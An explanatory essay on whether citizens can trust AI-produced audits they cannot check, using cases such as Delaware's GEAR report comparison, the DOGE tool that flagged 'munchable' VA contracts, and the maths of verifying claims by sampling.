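# Whether Citizens Can Trust AI-Produced Audits and Explanations They Cannot Check

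## What an AI-produced audit is and what trusting one means

An AI-produced audit is an examination of records against stated criteria in which an AI system does most of the reading and judging. The records can be a city's budget, a ministry's contracts, a company's accounts or somebody else's audit report. The criteria define what counts as waste, a breach of the rules or a misleading claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process a long document in minutes and answer in plain prose, so a citizen can now start an audit at almost no cost. Most people who read the answer have neither the time nor the training to check it. Whether they can trust it anyway is partly a question about AI and partly the old question of relying on experts.

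### A press release and a 79-page report

On 5 November 2026 Governor Matt Meyer of Delaware published the annual report of the state's Government Efficiency and Accountability Review (GEAR), a programme that former governor John Carney set up to find savings and improve public services. *Governor Meyer Releases 2026 Gear Annual Report* (State of Delaware News, 2026) reports 164 agency projects with estimated lifetime savings of about $117 million.

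The local news outlet Delaware LIVE then used an AI tool to compare the two-page release with the 79-page report behind it, and described the test in *AI gives citizens a new way to check what government tells them*. It recommends that voters ask whether the release accurately represents the report. The comparison showed that the $117 million consists of planning estimates, not savings that the state has recorded in its budgets. It also turned up costly items that the governor's office had left out, including a replacement of the state's financial and payroll systems that may cost more than $150 million, and spending on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs for state employees, which the report projects to rise from $84.1 million to $127.5 million in a single year. Delaware LIVE noted that the claim was not false, because the release had used the word "estimated", and that the omissions did not prove an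 intention to mislead.

Suppose a reader wants to confirm the point about planning estimates. She has to get the report, probably from the GEAR Board's *Reports & Resources* page, where the board keeps its annual reports. Delaware LIVE gives no page number for the finding, so she must search 79 pages for the passage and read around it. Then she has to decide whether the passage covers the whole $117 million. CoastTV's *Delaware GEAR report identifies $117 million in estimated government savings* mentions that the state's budget office "documented" more than $76 million in savings from property purchases, lease negotiations and improvements that landlords paid for. If that money is part of the $117 million, about two thirds of the total comes from deals that sound firmer than a planning estimate, and she needs to find out what "documented" means. To check whether the savings really are missing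 from the budgets, and not just whether the board says so, she has to read the budgets.

She could also ask whether anyone else noticed. At least one newsroom did, and it mentions no use of AI. CoastTV reported that the figure included projected savings and avoided costs, and covered the lifetime of the projects. A year earlier GEAR's director, Charles Clark, had described the previous total of $110 million as "rough order of magnitude savings", according to Delaware Public Media's *First GEAR report under Gov. Matt Meyer released* (2025). So the AI tool was very probably right, although the phrase "planning estimates" comes from one outlet's account.

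Earlier coverage put the estimate at $101 million in 2024 and $110 million in 2025, which a comparison of one release with one report could easily miss. The estimate covers a running portfolio of projects, so a resident who hears about $117 million in savings is probably hearing mostly last year's number again. *2026 GEAR report shows $117 million in savings* (Durán, 2026) keeps "estimated" in the body but drops it from the headline, and it opens with "hundreds of millions in savings", which the figure does not support.

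### Audit, verdict, explanation

In accounting, "audit" suggests an independent professional who follows published standards and signs the result. The Delaware test had no such person, and AI-produced audits need not have one. They need records, a criterion and a judgement. In Delaware, the records were two documents and the criterion was accurate representation. The verdict, meaning the audit's conclusion, was roughly "accurate but incomplete". The explanation, meaning the reasons offered for the verdict, was the point about planning estimates and the list of omissions. A language model generates both its verdict and its explanation as text, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the verdict.

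Even this small example is ambiguous in two ways. First, "accurately represents" could mean that every sentence in the release is true, in which case the release passes. It could also mean that someone who read only the release would get a fair picture of the report, in which case the omission of a $150 million computer project matters. Whoever chooses between these readings settles much of the verdict before the tool is run. Second, it is unclear who made which judgements. Delaware LIVE credits the AI with finding the differences, but the judgement that nobody had shown deliberate deception reads like a journalist's. People who believe the article are trusting some mixture of the two, without knowing how much each contributed.

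### Who runs the audit, and on whom

It makes a large difference who runs the tool. A citizen who runs it on public documents chooses the question herself and can open the source if she wants to. Javaid (2026), in *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, reported that some voters in the 2026 midterm elections were asking chatbots to help them research their ballots and even decide their votes. The Delaware test looks like a similar case, but the outlet's readers are further removed, because they have a journalist's description of the tool's output and somebody else picked the documents.

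A public body may instead use the tool to audit others, as when a tax office checks returns, an audit court checks the towns it supervises, or a legislature checks an agency's files. These bodies have the power to act on a verdict, so the audited party can lose money or a contract because of an error. The records are often confidential, so the public has nothing to compare the conclusion with.

An organisation may also run the tool on itself. *Can generative AI make public finance truly accessible?*, by Eduardo Araujo, a civil servant in the treasury of the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, describes a similar case. In TransparencIA, a 2023 pilot, the state's transparency agency and a software company designed a WhatsApp chatbot to answer questions about public spending. The chatbot was built to retrieve figures rather than judge them, so it was an audit only in a thin sense. But it shares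 an awkward feature with self-auditing, because the government whose spending is in question also supplies the data and helps build the tool.

The system ran on GPT-3.5 and was accurate 75 per cent of the time in tests. The plan was to serve 20,000 users. If each asked one question a month, 5,000 people a month would get a wrong answer. At the 95 per cent accuracy that Araujo imagines for newer models, 1,000 still would. GPT-3.5 is very old by the standards of 2026, so its score is a poor guide to current models. A better model would not resolve Araujo's other worry, which is who is accountable when the system misreports spending.

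### Three questions inside "can we trust it?"

People who ask whether they can trust an AI-produced audit usually want to know whether its verdict is correct, whether a reader has good reason to believe it, and whether the reader understands it. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same audit and the same reader.

Whether a verdict is correct depends on the criteria and the records, not on what anybody believes, but whether a reader has good reason to accept it depends on the reader's position. A resident who accepts the Delaware verdict because she dislikes the governor has a correct belief, but she would have accepted the verdict even if it had been false. If a careful voter relies on a tool with an excellent record and it happens to be wrong that day, he believes something false, though it is hard to say what he should have done differently.

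Reliance means accepting or acting on a system's output, regardless of how one feels about the system. Calibrated trust means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single success, such as the one in Delaware, does not show whether the people who believed the output were skilled or lucky, because someone who accepts everything would have done equally well. Measuring calibration requires cases in which the tool was wrong.

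A reader who understands a finding, rather than just believing it, can explain it, apply it to a new case and criticise it. The key idea in the Delaware case, reported by Delaware LIVE, is that making an employee more productive does not by itself reduce what taxpayers pay, whereas cutting a rent or selling a vehicle can. Two items in CoastTV's story can be used to test whether a reader has understood this. The Department of Health and Social Services got rid of 109 underused cars and other transport assets, for an estimated saving of $5.17 million over seven years, or roughly $740,000 a year. It also abolished some fees for drink-driving screenings, saving the people who paid them an estimated $347,250. Having fewer vehicles can lower the state's spending, whereas abolishing a fee benefits the people who used to pay it but does not help the state's budget. A reader who has only learned to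 repeat "those are planning estimates" cannot tell the two apart, and would not think to ask whether the $117 million includes savings that went to fee payers rather than the state.

### Why cheap analysis looked like a remedy

The hope that AI could improve public accountability starts from an argument about voters called rational ignorance, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Studying the records is worth about *p* × *q* × *B* to a voter, where *B* is how much better off she would be under the better candidate, *p* is the chance that her vote decides the election, and *q* is the chance that studying moves her vote to the better candidate. With invented but generous numbers of $10,000 for *B*, one in 100,000 for *p* and one in ten for *q*, that is one cent. Reading 79 pages at two minutes a page takes more than two and a half hours, or about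 $53 of her time at $20 an hour. Each voter therefore does better to stay ignorant, though the electorate as a whole would gain if more people read.

If an AI tool cuts the comparison to ten minutes, its cost falls from $53 to a little over $3, which is still some 300 times the benefit. This calculation therefore gives no reason to expect that most voters will start auditing their governments. The tool is more likely to affect people who already had some other motive, such as curiosity, annoyance, a sense of duty or a job at a newspaper, but found hours of reading too much. One of them can then inform thousands of others, as the Delaware outlet tried to do.

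Delaware LIVE advises voters to ask the system for the page or passage behind an answer and compare it with the original. This is good advice, but a voter for whom the report was never worth opening has hardly more reason to open it to verify a summary that already seems clear. The easier summaries are to get, the more of them she will collect without checking.

Many people who do find time to look at public accounts still cannot make sense of them. Citizens Union's *Making Government Readable* observes that a 200-page PDF makes information technically public but leaves most people with no practical way to understand it. In 2009 Brazil required all of its 5,570 municipalities to publish their spending online in real time, and the country now has some 11,000 transparency portals. Araujo reports that barely a third of users can make sense of the data on them.

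In a 2013 article on open data, Tiago Peixoto, a specialist in citizen participation, described four steps from publication to accountability. The government discloses information; the information reaches its intended public; members of that public can process it and react; and officials respond, or the public sanctions them through some institution. A failure at any step stops the process. AI tools help mainly with processing, which is plainly a weak step in Brazil. They do little for disclosure and cannot repair bad records (only 22 per cent of Brazilian state portals keep consistent, reliable data, according to Araujo). They also cannot directly make an official act on a well-founded complaint.

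For Araujo, the main difficulty is that last step. He thinks the barriers to transparency lie in institutions that benefit from complexity, and that technology achieves nothing without political will. His own examples suggest this is a bit too strong, since officials evidently do respond some of the time. He cites a World Bank analysis of 38 studies as evidence that openness reduces corruption and borrowing costs, and South Korean experiments in which budget transparency cut waste by 23 per cent. A tool that acts on only one step may also affect the others. Delaware LIVE expects officials to come under pressure to make clearer and more defensible claims once they know voters can examine the original documents. Nobody has shown this yet, but it is a reasonable hope.

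### The scrutable state

Legal scholars have extended the same hope to the courts and legislatures that oversee government agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American administrative law has been stuck since 1887 in a "capability-accountability trap". Governing railways, air pollution or medicines requires expert agencies, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less its overseers can follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens acknowledged this difficulty during the deliberations over *Chevron*, the 1984 case that became the basis for judicial deference to agencies: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

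Caputo says the missing quantity is scrutability, meaning how easily the people who must oversee or contest government action can understand it. Outsiders should be able to follow the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision, and to tell which official or institution is responsible for it. He treats scrutability as a precondition of accountability. Courts have mostly pursued it by demanding records, reasons and procedure, and these demands have piled up until the procedure itself became hard to follow. For example, a recent revision of the federal limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page preamble explaining it.

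Caputo thinks AI could directly help judges, legislators and the public understand agency decisions, if they use it to question large records and bring out the assumptions on which an agency's conclusion depends. Agencies are also adopting AI themselves, with 3,611 reported uses across the federal government, 445 of them "high-impact". He proposes three legal devices to govern this use. A Model and System Dossier would add to the record of a decision the purpose, testing, monitoring and version of each AI system behind it. A material-model-change trigger would define when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, and so requires new legal process. Under "deference to audit", courts would verify that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise as such.

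All of this is a proposal. Caputo believes that existing technology could support the basic design, given testing in each field and legal safeguards, but he regards a fuller check on the substance of agency decisions as more speculative. For citizens, the weak spot is deference to audit, because the agency would be examining its own systems and has an obvious interest in a clean result. Their protection would depend on the standards and on the court's ability to apply them. Using one evaluation for many decisions makes the scheme affordable, but a poor evaluation could let many bad decisions through. A generalist judge would have to tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, and it is not clear that this is any easier than the technical question that confused Stevens.

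## How an AI audit turns records into a verdict, and where errors enter

People need to know the steps between the records and the verdict to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. An auditor, human or machine, chooses a question and criteria, obtains records, extracts facts from them, classifies each item, adds up the results and writes a summary. Each step uses the previous step's output without rechecking it, so an early mistake affects the later steps, and the finished text often shows no sign of it.

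One AI-produced audit is unusually well documented because reporters obtained its code. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for US military veterans, had 76,000 contracts by its own count. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, assigned the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no health care or government experience. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica (2025) reported that Lavingia started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI language model twice, once to extract basic facts and once to judge whether the contract was "munchable", his word for something to cancel. It flagged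 more than 2,000 contracts.

### Choosing the question and the criteria

This stage should turn somebody's purpose into instructions precise enough to apply to a document. The VA said its review was meant to ensure that each contract benefited veterans and was a good use of taxpayers' money. Lavingia's prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with every contract, instead tested roughly how far the work was from patient care. Direct patient care was "Level 0" and safe, as were "Level 1" contracts for necessary consultants whose work the VA could not take in-house. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were "munchable", as were services that the VA's own employees could easily take over. Those last two rules mattered most, according to ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprints much of the prompt with comments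 from outside experts.

The prompt does not define "core medical/benefits", a necessary consultant, or diversity, equity and inclusion, although contracts for the last of these were to be cancelled. One line tells the model to "distinguish" medical from psychosocial support without indicating which to keep. Some rules conflict. Maintenance of critical medical equipment was to be kept, but "healthcare technology management", the usual name for maintaining medical equipment, was munchable.

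The model put several contracts for VA internet service on the list, with the justification that they were many layers removed from clinical care. ProPublica counts these as errors, and the VA plainly needs the internet. But the model had applied the rule much as Lavingia wrote it, so a better model would have made the same mistake more consistently.

The in-house rule had a similar defect. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because the prompt listed their services as easy to bring in-house. Doing so requires available staff, but the VA had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that some of these services are cheaper to buy and that bringing them in-house could draw people away from patient care.

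The prompt also contains clarifications "based on past analysis errors", all about contract types that an earlier version had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably found that version not aggressive enough. If an auditor corrects misses but not false alarms, the tool gradually flags more.

None of this is visible in a verdict. Nearly every justification contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", which reads like an established standard but came from a prompt that a newcomer to the agency wrote in a hurry.

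### Obtaining the records

The auditor next applies the criteria to documents, and the typical error at this stage is to treat part of the record as the whole. Lavingia's code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. This puzzled the experts ProPublica consulted, because OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than fifty times as long. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for.

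The opening pages of a government contract hold mostly summary information, but the prompt required judgements that depend on the rest. For example, the model had to consider whether maintenance prices appeared reasonable, but the prompt included no prices for comparison. The model also had to flag diversity contracts, but it flagged very few on that ground, probably because such details rarely appear on the first pages. A justification written from the first 2,500 words looks the same as one written from the full contract, so only someone with the code can see the cut-off.

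Records can also be incomplete before any tool processes them. *Openwashing by Architecture* (Peixoto, 2026) describes such a case in a middle-income Latin American country, under the pseudonym "Republic of Apertura". Its government publishes spending data through an API, which lets software request data directly. The data cover hundreds of public bodies over more than a decade, with separate fields for money granted in the budget (appropriations), money committed and money paid.

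Peixoto built a simple AI tool to query this feed and used it to examine one oversight institution. The tool pulled several hundred budget lines, added them up by year and drew clean charts of how much of its budget the institution had spent. For the most recent year, the appropriations in the feed came to roughly one-fifth of the real amount, which Peixoto reconstructed from parliamentary testimony, press reports and the institution's own audit documents. The finance ministry has fuller figures on a separate portal, but it presents them as dashboards, where a person has to click through filters and read numbers off charts.

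The AI did not hedge. A language model can express doubt when its input gives grounds for it, such as an error message, an empty field or two figures that disagree, but here every line was valid and no note marked the extract as partial. Checking the ratios would not have revealed the error either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institution received 100 million and paid out 80 million, and that the feed holds a fifth of each, 20 million and 16 million. The tool then correctly reports that the institution spent 80 per cent of its budget but gives the budget as a fifth of its true size, and the correct ratio makes the wrong total more believable.

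Peixoto concludes that AI makes such gaps easier to expose, because so many more people can now query the data. His own test only partly supports this, since the tool produced the wrong total and he found the gap by looking elsewhere. He recommends that tools compare every feed with at least one independent source, and that governments publish what fraction of their records each extract contains. The comparison is expensive and hard to automate, as he admits, so AI will save less work than its promoters expect.

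Readers cannot check this case either, because Peixoto withholds the country's name. Nobody else can query the feed, read the testimony or find out whether the missing four-fifths have an ordinary explanation, such as a category of transfers that the feed omits by design. The government cannot answer him either. He describes his evidence, which comes from one institution in one country, as a "micro-sample". It is enough to show that this kind of failure can happen without a visible fault, but not how common such feeds are.

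### Extracting facts

Extraction turns pages into a table. In the first pass, Lavingia asked the model for each contract's number, supplier, description, total value and several other items. The typical error at this stage is a wrong but plausible entry. For example, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, nearly a thousand times less.

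ProPublica found that errors of this kind occurred when the model had an outdated version of the contract or picked up an irrelevant number from the page. The same value may have come up so often because it recurs in the standard wording of many contracts, though that is a guess. The step was also unnecessary, because public databases such as USASpending already hold the correct values. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury under Obama, said DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". Lavingia accepted that his approach caused errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

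How easily a person can spot an extraction error depends on how much of the output they see. One contract worth $34 million is unremarkable in an agency of this size. Anyone who sorted the whole column would have noticed more than a thousand identical values adding up to about $37 billion. A contractor or citizen who received only the verdict on one contract could not see that pattern.

Official auditors now use AI at this stage too. The VA's inspector general, its independent watchdog, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections of health facilities, according to Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The inspectors can recheck a transcript if something looks odd, but outsiders normally see only the published report.

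Extraction can also miss facts, and missing facts are harder to notice than wrong ones. The VA has used a tool called Automated Decision Support since December 2021 to gather veterans' records and summarise the medical evidence for disability claims. Employees complain that it regularly misses key details. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, the VA counted about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence for claims in fiscal year 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The VA denies that the tool is responsible, and these totals do not show whether it is, because they include human mistakes and would also rise with the number of claims.

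### Classifying

The second pass took the same 10,000 characters and the criteria, and returned a label and a reason. Some of its errors contradict the prompt. Lavingia had listed seventeen kinds of audit, inspection and review as important exceptions, including compliance audits of medical billing and coding, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts. In one case it described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and then classed them as a "soft service", which made them munchable. A reader can spot this contradiction by comparing the prompt with the output, without any knowledge of health care.

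Another contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. The first pass failed and filled every field with "Not found". The second pass still labelled the contract munchable, citing a lack of evidence of clinical support and assuming that the services were administrative. Unlike the Apertura feed, this input was visibly empty, so the model had good reason to hedge. But in the parts of the prompt that ProPublica reprinted, the only alternative to a yes or a no is "N/A", which Lavingia reserved for modifications of existing contracts. One more line in the prompt would have been enough to add a "cannot tell" category.

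The reason given for the ceiling-lift verdict included the words "without evidence" and "assuming", so an attentive reader could have caught the problem, but only by seeing the full justification rather than a list that showed just the label.

ProPublica's examples prove that the tool made many serious mistakes, but they do not show how often it was wrong. The reporters looked mainly at contracts that the tool had flagged, so their count leaves out wasteful contracts that it missed. Measuring the error rate would require someone who knows the VA to judge a random sample of contracts without seeing the tool's labels. Even then, the result would depend on whether that person applied Lavingia's criteria or better ones.

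Mistakes at different stages also accumulate. If obtaining, extracting and classifying each went right for 95 per cent of contracts, and the errors were independent, about 86 per cent of contracts would pass through all three stages without error (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In a list of 2,000 contracts, about 285 would have at least one error. Independence is not very realistic, though, because a long and badly scanned contract is likely to cause trouble at every stage.

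### Adding up

Adding up the table's entries gives the total. This step is the most mechanical and the easiest to leave to ordinary software, but it produced the largest errors at the VA, apparently without AI being involved. In May 2025 the department told Congress that it had terminated 446 contract actions worth about $120.9 billion. In a letter the following month (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate the cancellations. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) describes the findings, which the inspector general's office published in September 2026.

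Of the 446 actions, 78 had never been terminated and 11 had been reversed. Sixteen were listed at $1 billion or more, but none of those was worth more than $150 million. One contract listed at over $21 billion was worth about $74 million. Across its whole review, the inspector general's office counted 435 terminated actions with a combined value of $1.1 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million, compared with the $271 million average implied by the list that went to Congress.

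One official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated contract values. Another pointed to employees who did not know the vocabulary of federal contracting. Military Times reports no finding that Lavingia's tool was at fault, and it would be unfair to attribute the $120.9 billion to the tool just because that figure resembles the $34 million contracts.

Errors are harder to see in a total than at any earlier step, because readers see one number instead of hundreds. The VA had also submitted the list behind its total, so the inspector general could find the errors by checking the entries one by one, but this took until sixteen months after the submission.

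### Writing the summary

The final stage turns tables and totals into something people will read, and the usual error is to leave out a qualification. The inspector general explained that the $1.1 billion is the full value of the terminated contracts over their lifetimes. It includes money that the VA had already paid, and it leaves out the cost of ending the agreements early, which had reached about $10.6 million for 117 completed settlements. The VA's press secretary responded that the report confirmed savings of more than $1 billion, treating total value as savings. The headline about Delaware similarly left out the word "estimated".

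Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below. The order implied a conclusion, but the list didn't indicate which entries the model had guessed.

Language models, like people, sometimes drop qualifications when they summarize. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured how often this happens. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and compared each summary with its original to find claims that had become broader, such as a result about the patients in one trial restated as a claim about patients in general. Three prominent models of the time, including ChatGPT-4o, did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds that a summary contained such a claim were nearly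 five times as high for the models as for human writers. The study did not test budget reports, but the same kind of error there would turn "projected savings over the life of the project" into "savings".

The largest test of AI citations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found a serious sourcing problem in 31 per cent of the answers, meaning that the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong. One answer in five had a major accuracy problem, and 45 per cent had at least one significant problem of some kind.

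Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and neither used public accounts, so the percentages do not apply directly to a budget audit in late 2026. The broadcasters' 31 per cent is also a share of answers, not claims. If a typical answer made ten sourced claims, and errors were independent, an error rate of under 4 per cent per claim would be enough to put at least one error in 31 per cent of answers. A tool with that rate would seem reliable to anyone who checked two or three of its citations. An audit report with a hundred sourced claims would contain three or four errors on average, and would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing none.

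### Who was supposed to catch the errors

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," and compared doing so to driving into a lake because Google Maps gave that route. His defence was that other people would vet the list before they cancelled anything. He and the VA both maintain that staff reviewed everything on it, ProPublica reported.

The inspector general found that the VA had set up procedures for reviewing contracts and that its contracting officials generally followed federal rules. But the conditions for review were poor. On 21 February 2025, more than three weeks before Lavingia arrived, VA leaders told officials to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. DOGE representatives and senior advisers ordered the terminations four days later, before some reviews were finished. An internal email from the same period gave staff at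 most 255 characters to explain why the VA should keep a contract.

All of that concerns earlier lists, so it cannot show how carefully anyone vetted Lavingia's. It does show that review worked when people had time for it, because the number of contracts up for termination fell as the reviews went on. The VA also reinstated 100 of the 535 actions it had terminated at some point, nearly one in five. One of the reinstated actions covered financial audits of invoices from contractors who examine disabled veterans. The VA ended it on 25 February, before the tool existed, and brought it back about six months later. People drawing up lists by hand had therefore made the same kind of error that the model soon made with its "soft services".

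By June 2025 ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It is unclear whether the tool caused these cancellations. VA employees told the reporters that the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions. People outside the agency therefore also had to take on trust the assurance that a person had reviewed every verdict.

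### How the faults came to light

The investigation began when a source approached a reporter, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). The source supplied internal documents, then an SD card with the code and some of the first results. The reporters checked public contracting websites to see which of the flagged contracts the VA had cancelled, and talked to people who knew what the contractors did. They also showed the material to half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement.

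Which errors the reporters could find depended on which documents they had. From the prompt alone, they could see the undefined terms and the 10,000-character limit, and a careful reader could have predicted errors from these. To confirm that errors had occurred, the reporters needed the results, which included a column of $34 million contracts. By comparing the results with the prompt, they could see that the model had not followed its instructions about audits. To find the ceiling-lift error, they also needed the contract, which describes the lifts as "critical safety devices".

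The public had less information. In late March, with Musk's approval, Lavingia had posted a version of the script on the code-sharing site GitHub because he wanted people to see how the VA was thinking about its contracts. The results were not public, so outsiders could read the criteria but not learn which contracts had failed them. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he spoke about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*, and he agreed to talk to ProPublica on the record only after his dismissal.

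VA contractors had also found the script, and some messaged Lavingia to ask why they had lost a contract or how to avoid losing one. Lavingia thought it was good that they could see the rules. The rules were also easy to exploit, since a supplier who knows that the model reads only the first 2,500 words can put "direct patient care" on page one.

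## Which claims are cheap to check and which are not

Lavingia built the first version of his contract tool in about a day, but finding its errors took reporters and outside specialists. Verification asymmetry is the difference in effort between producing a claim and checking it. Either task can take more effort, and one audit report usually contains claims of both kinds.

### Easier to check than to do, and the reverse

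Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses this example to argue that generative AI's unreliability matters much less where people can check an answer far more easily than they could find it.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares the work of completing various tasks with the work of checking the results. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test for AI systems that search the web, can require visiting hundreds of sites, though a person who already has the answer can often confirm it quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Somebody can propose a diet of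 bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

His Instagram example is less convincing. He thinks any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, although engineers took years to write it. But often only the visible part of the work is easy to check. A layperson can see that the pages load, but she can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

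A finished audit report is slow to check, more like an essay than a solved sudoku. If it contains 200 claims and a reader needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes her nearly 17 hours. That is still less time than a human auditor who spent weeks on the report needed to write it. A language model can write the same report in minutes, so she can now receive many more reports than she could ever check.

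Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can judge code without reading it. In an audit, the preparation is often as simple as adding a page number. If 500 readers each need 20 minutes to find an uncited passage in a 79-page report, they spend about 167 hours in total that a page number would have saved.

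### From a page number to "nothing else found"

The easiest claim to check is a quotation with a page number. The reader can check the page in a minute or two, and a text search exposes a quotation that the AI invented. This confirms only that the words appear in the source. Finding out whether other pages qualify them takes longer, as it would for the $117 million in Delaware.

A sum is easy to check if the audit lists its entries. Software can quickly re-add the 446 contract values that the VA sent to Congress, but re-adding them doesn't show whether one of those contracts was worth $21 billion. Each entry is a separate claim, and checking it requires finding the contract or a database that records its value.

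Classifications take more work to check than counts, because the checker has to read each item and apply a criterion to it. Election audits show the difference. Kansas had three very close statewide races in November 2026, and KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits* reports that checking the ballots shifted fewer than 100 votes in those races, out of 1.119 million cast. The state's elections director attributed the differences to voters who had circled a name, half-filled an oval or otherwise marked the ballot oddly, and not to the counting machines. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) similarly reports 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots, only 14 of which involved ballots printed by a machine.

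Checkers make mistakes too. Wyoming required its counties to hand-count 5 per cent of ballots in certain races in 2026 and compare the results with the machines. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reported that hand-counters in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced all ten to their own errors. Across the state, hand-counters most often had trouble recognising ballots with too many votes or none. If people struggle with that, they will also disagree about whether a contract is "core medical", so a reader's disagreement with an AI's classification is a reason to look again, not proof that the AI is wrong.

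Causal claims are hard to check because the records seldom contain the comparison that would test them. Testing whether software caused the VA's rising errors on disability claims would require error rates per claim, either from similar offices with and without the software or from before and after it was introduced. A citizen cannot produce these figures, but she can make the easier check of whether errors began rising before the software arrived.

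Records cannot settle a value judgement such as "this programme is wasteful". A reader can check the facts behind it, see whether the audit includes the criterion used, and apply her own criterion to the same facts. Two readers who agree on every fact may still disagree about the verdict, without either having made an error that the other could find.

The hardest claim to check may be that the auditor found nothing else of importance, which audits often leave unstated. A lucky reader may find a counterexample in a minute, but confirming the claim means repeating the whole search. Delaware LIVE could look for omissions because the state had published the full report behind its release. Without such a document, the reader doesn't know where to start.

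Under what Wei calls verifier's law, the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs huge numbers of attempts, each scored quickly and reliably. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. If he is right, AI auditors should improve fastest at quotations and sums. The remaining errors would be concentrated in classifications, causes and omissions, where readers are least able to find them. The law is more a rule of thumb than an established regularity, and a claim that is easy for a laboratory to check with an answer key may be hard for a citizen to check without one.

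### How much a few checks can find

Few readers will check every claim in a long report, so suppose one picks claims at random. If a share *f* of the claims is false, the probability that *n* picks are all true is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so her chance of catching at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 5 per cent of the claims are false, she needs 59 checks for a 95 per cent chance, which takes about five hours at five minutes each.

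The formula allows her to pick the same claim twice. If she never repeats a claim, a report of 200 claims requires somewhat fewer checks:

| False claims among 200 | Chance that 20 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 51 |
| 2 | 19% | 155 |
| 1 | 10% | 190 |

Checking a random sample of claims works reasonably well for finding errors in a sloppy report, but it is unlikely to find the single mistake in a careful one, even if that mistake is in the figure everybody quotes. Passing the checks does not prove much either, since a report in which 14 per cent of the claims were false would still pass 20 random checks about one time in twenty. All of this assumes that the reader recognises a false claim when she checks it, which is reasonable for quotations but optimistic for classifications.

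A reader can only sample claims that the report contains, so even if all 200 sampled claims had proved correct, the sample would not have revealed the budget lines missing from the Apertura feed.

She can do much better by giving large claims a larger chance of selection. The VA's list for Congress had 446 entries totalling $120.9 billion, and the sixteen listed at $1 billion or more were all wildly wrong. Ten entries picked with equal chances would have included at least one of the sixteen about 31 per cent of the time. If each dollar has the same chance of selection instead, which financial auditors call monetary-unit sampling, a $2 billion entry comes up twice as often as a $1 billion entry. The sixteen made up at least 30 per cent of the money, since one was listed at over $21 billion and the others at $1 billion or more. Ten draws weighted this way would have hit at least one of them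 97 per cent of the time.

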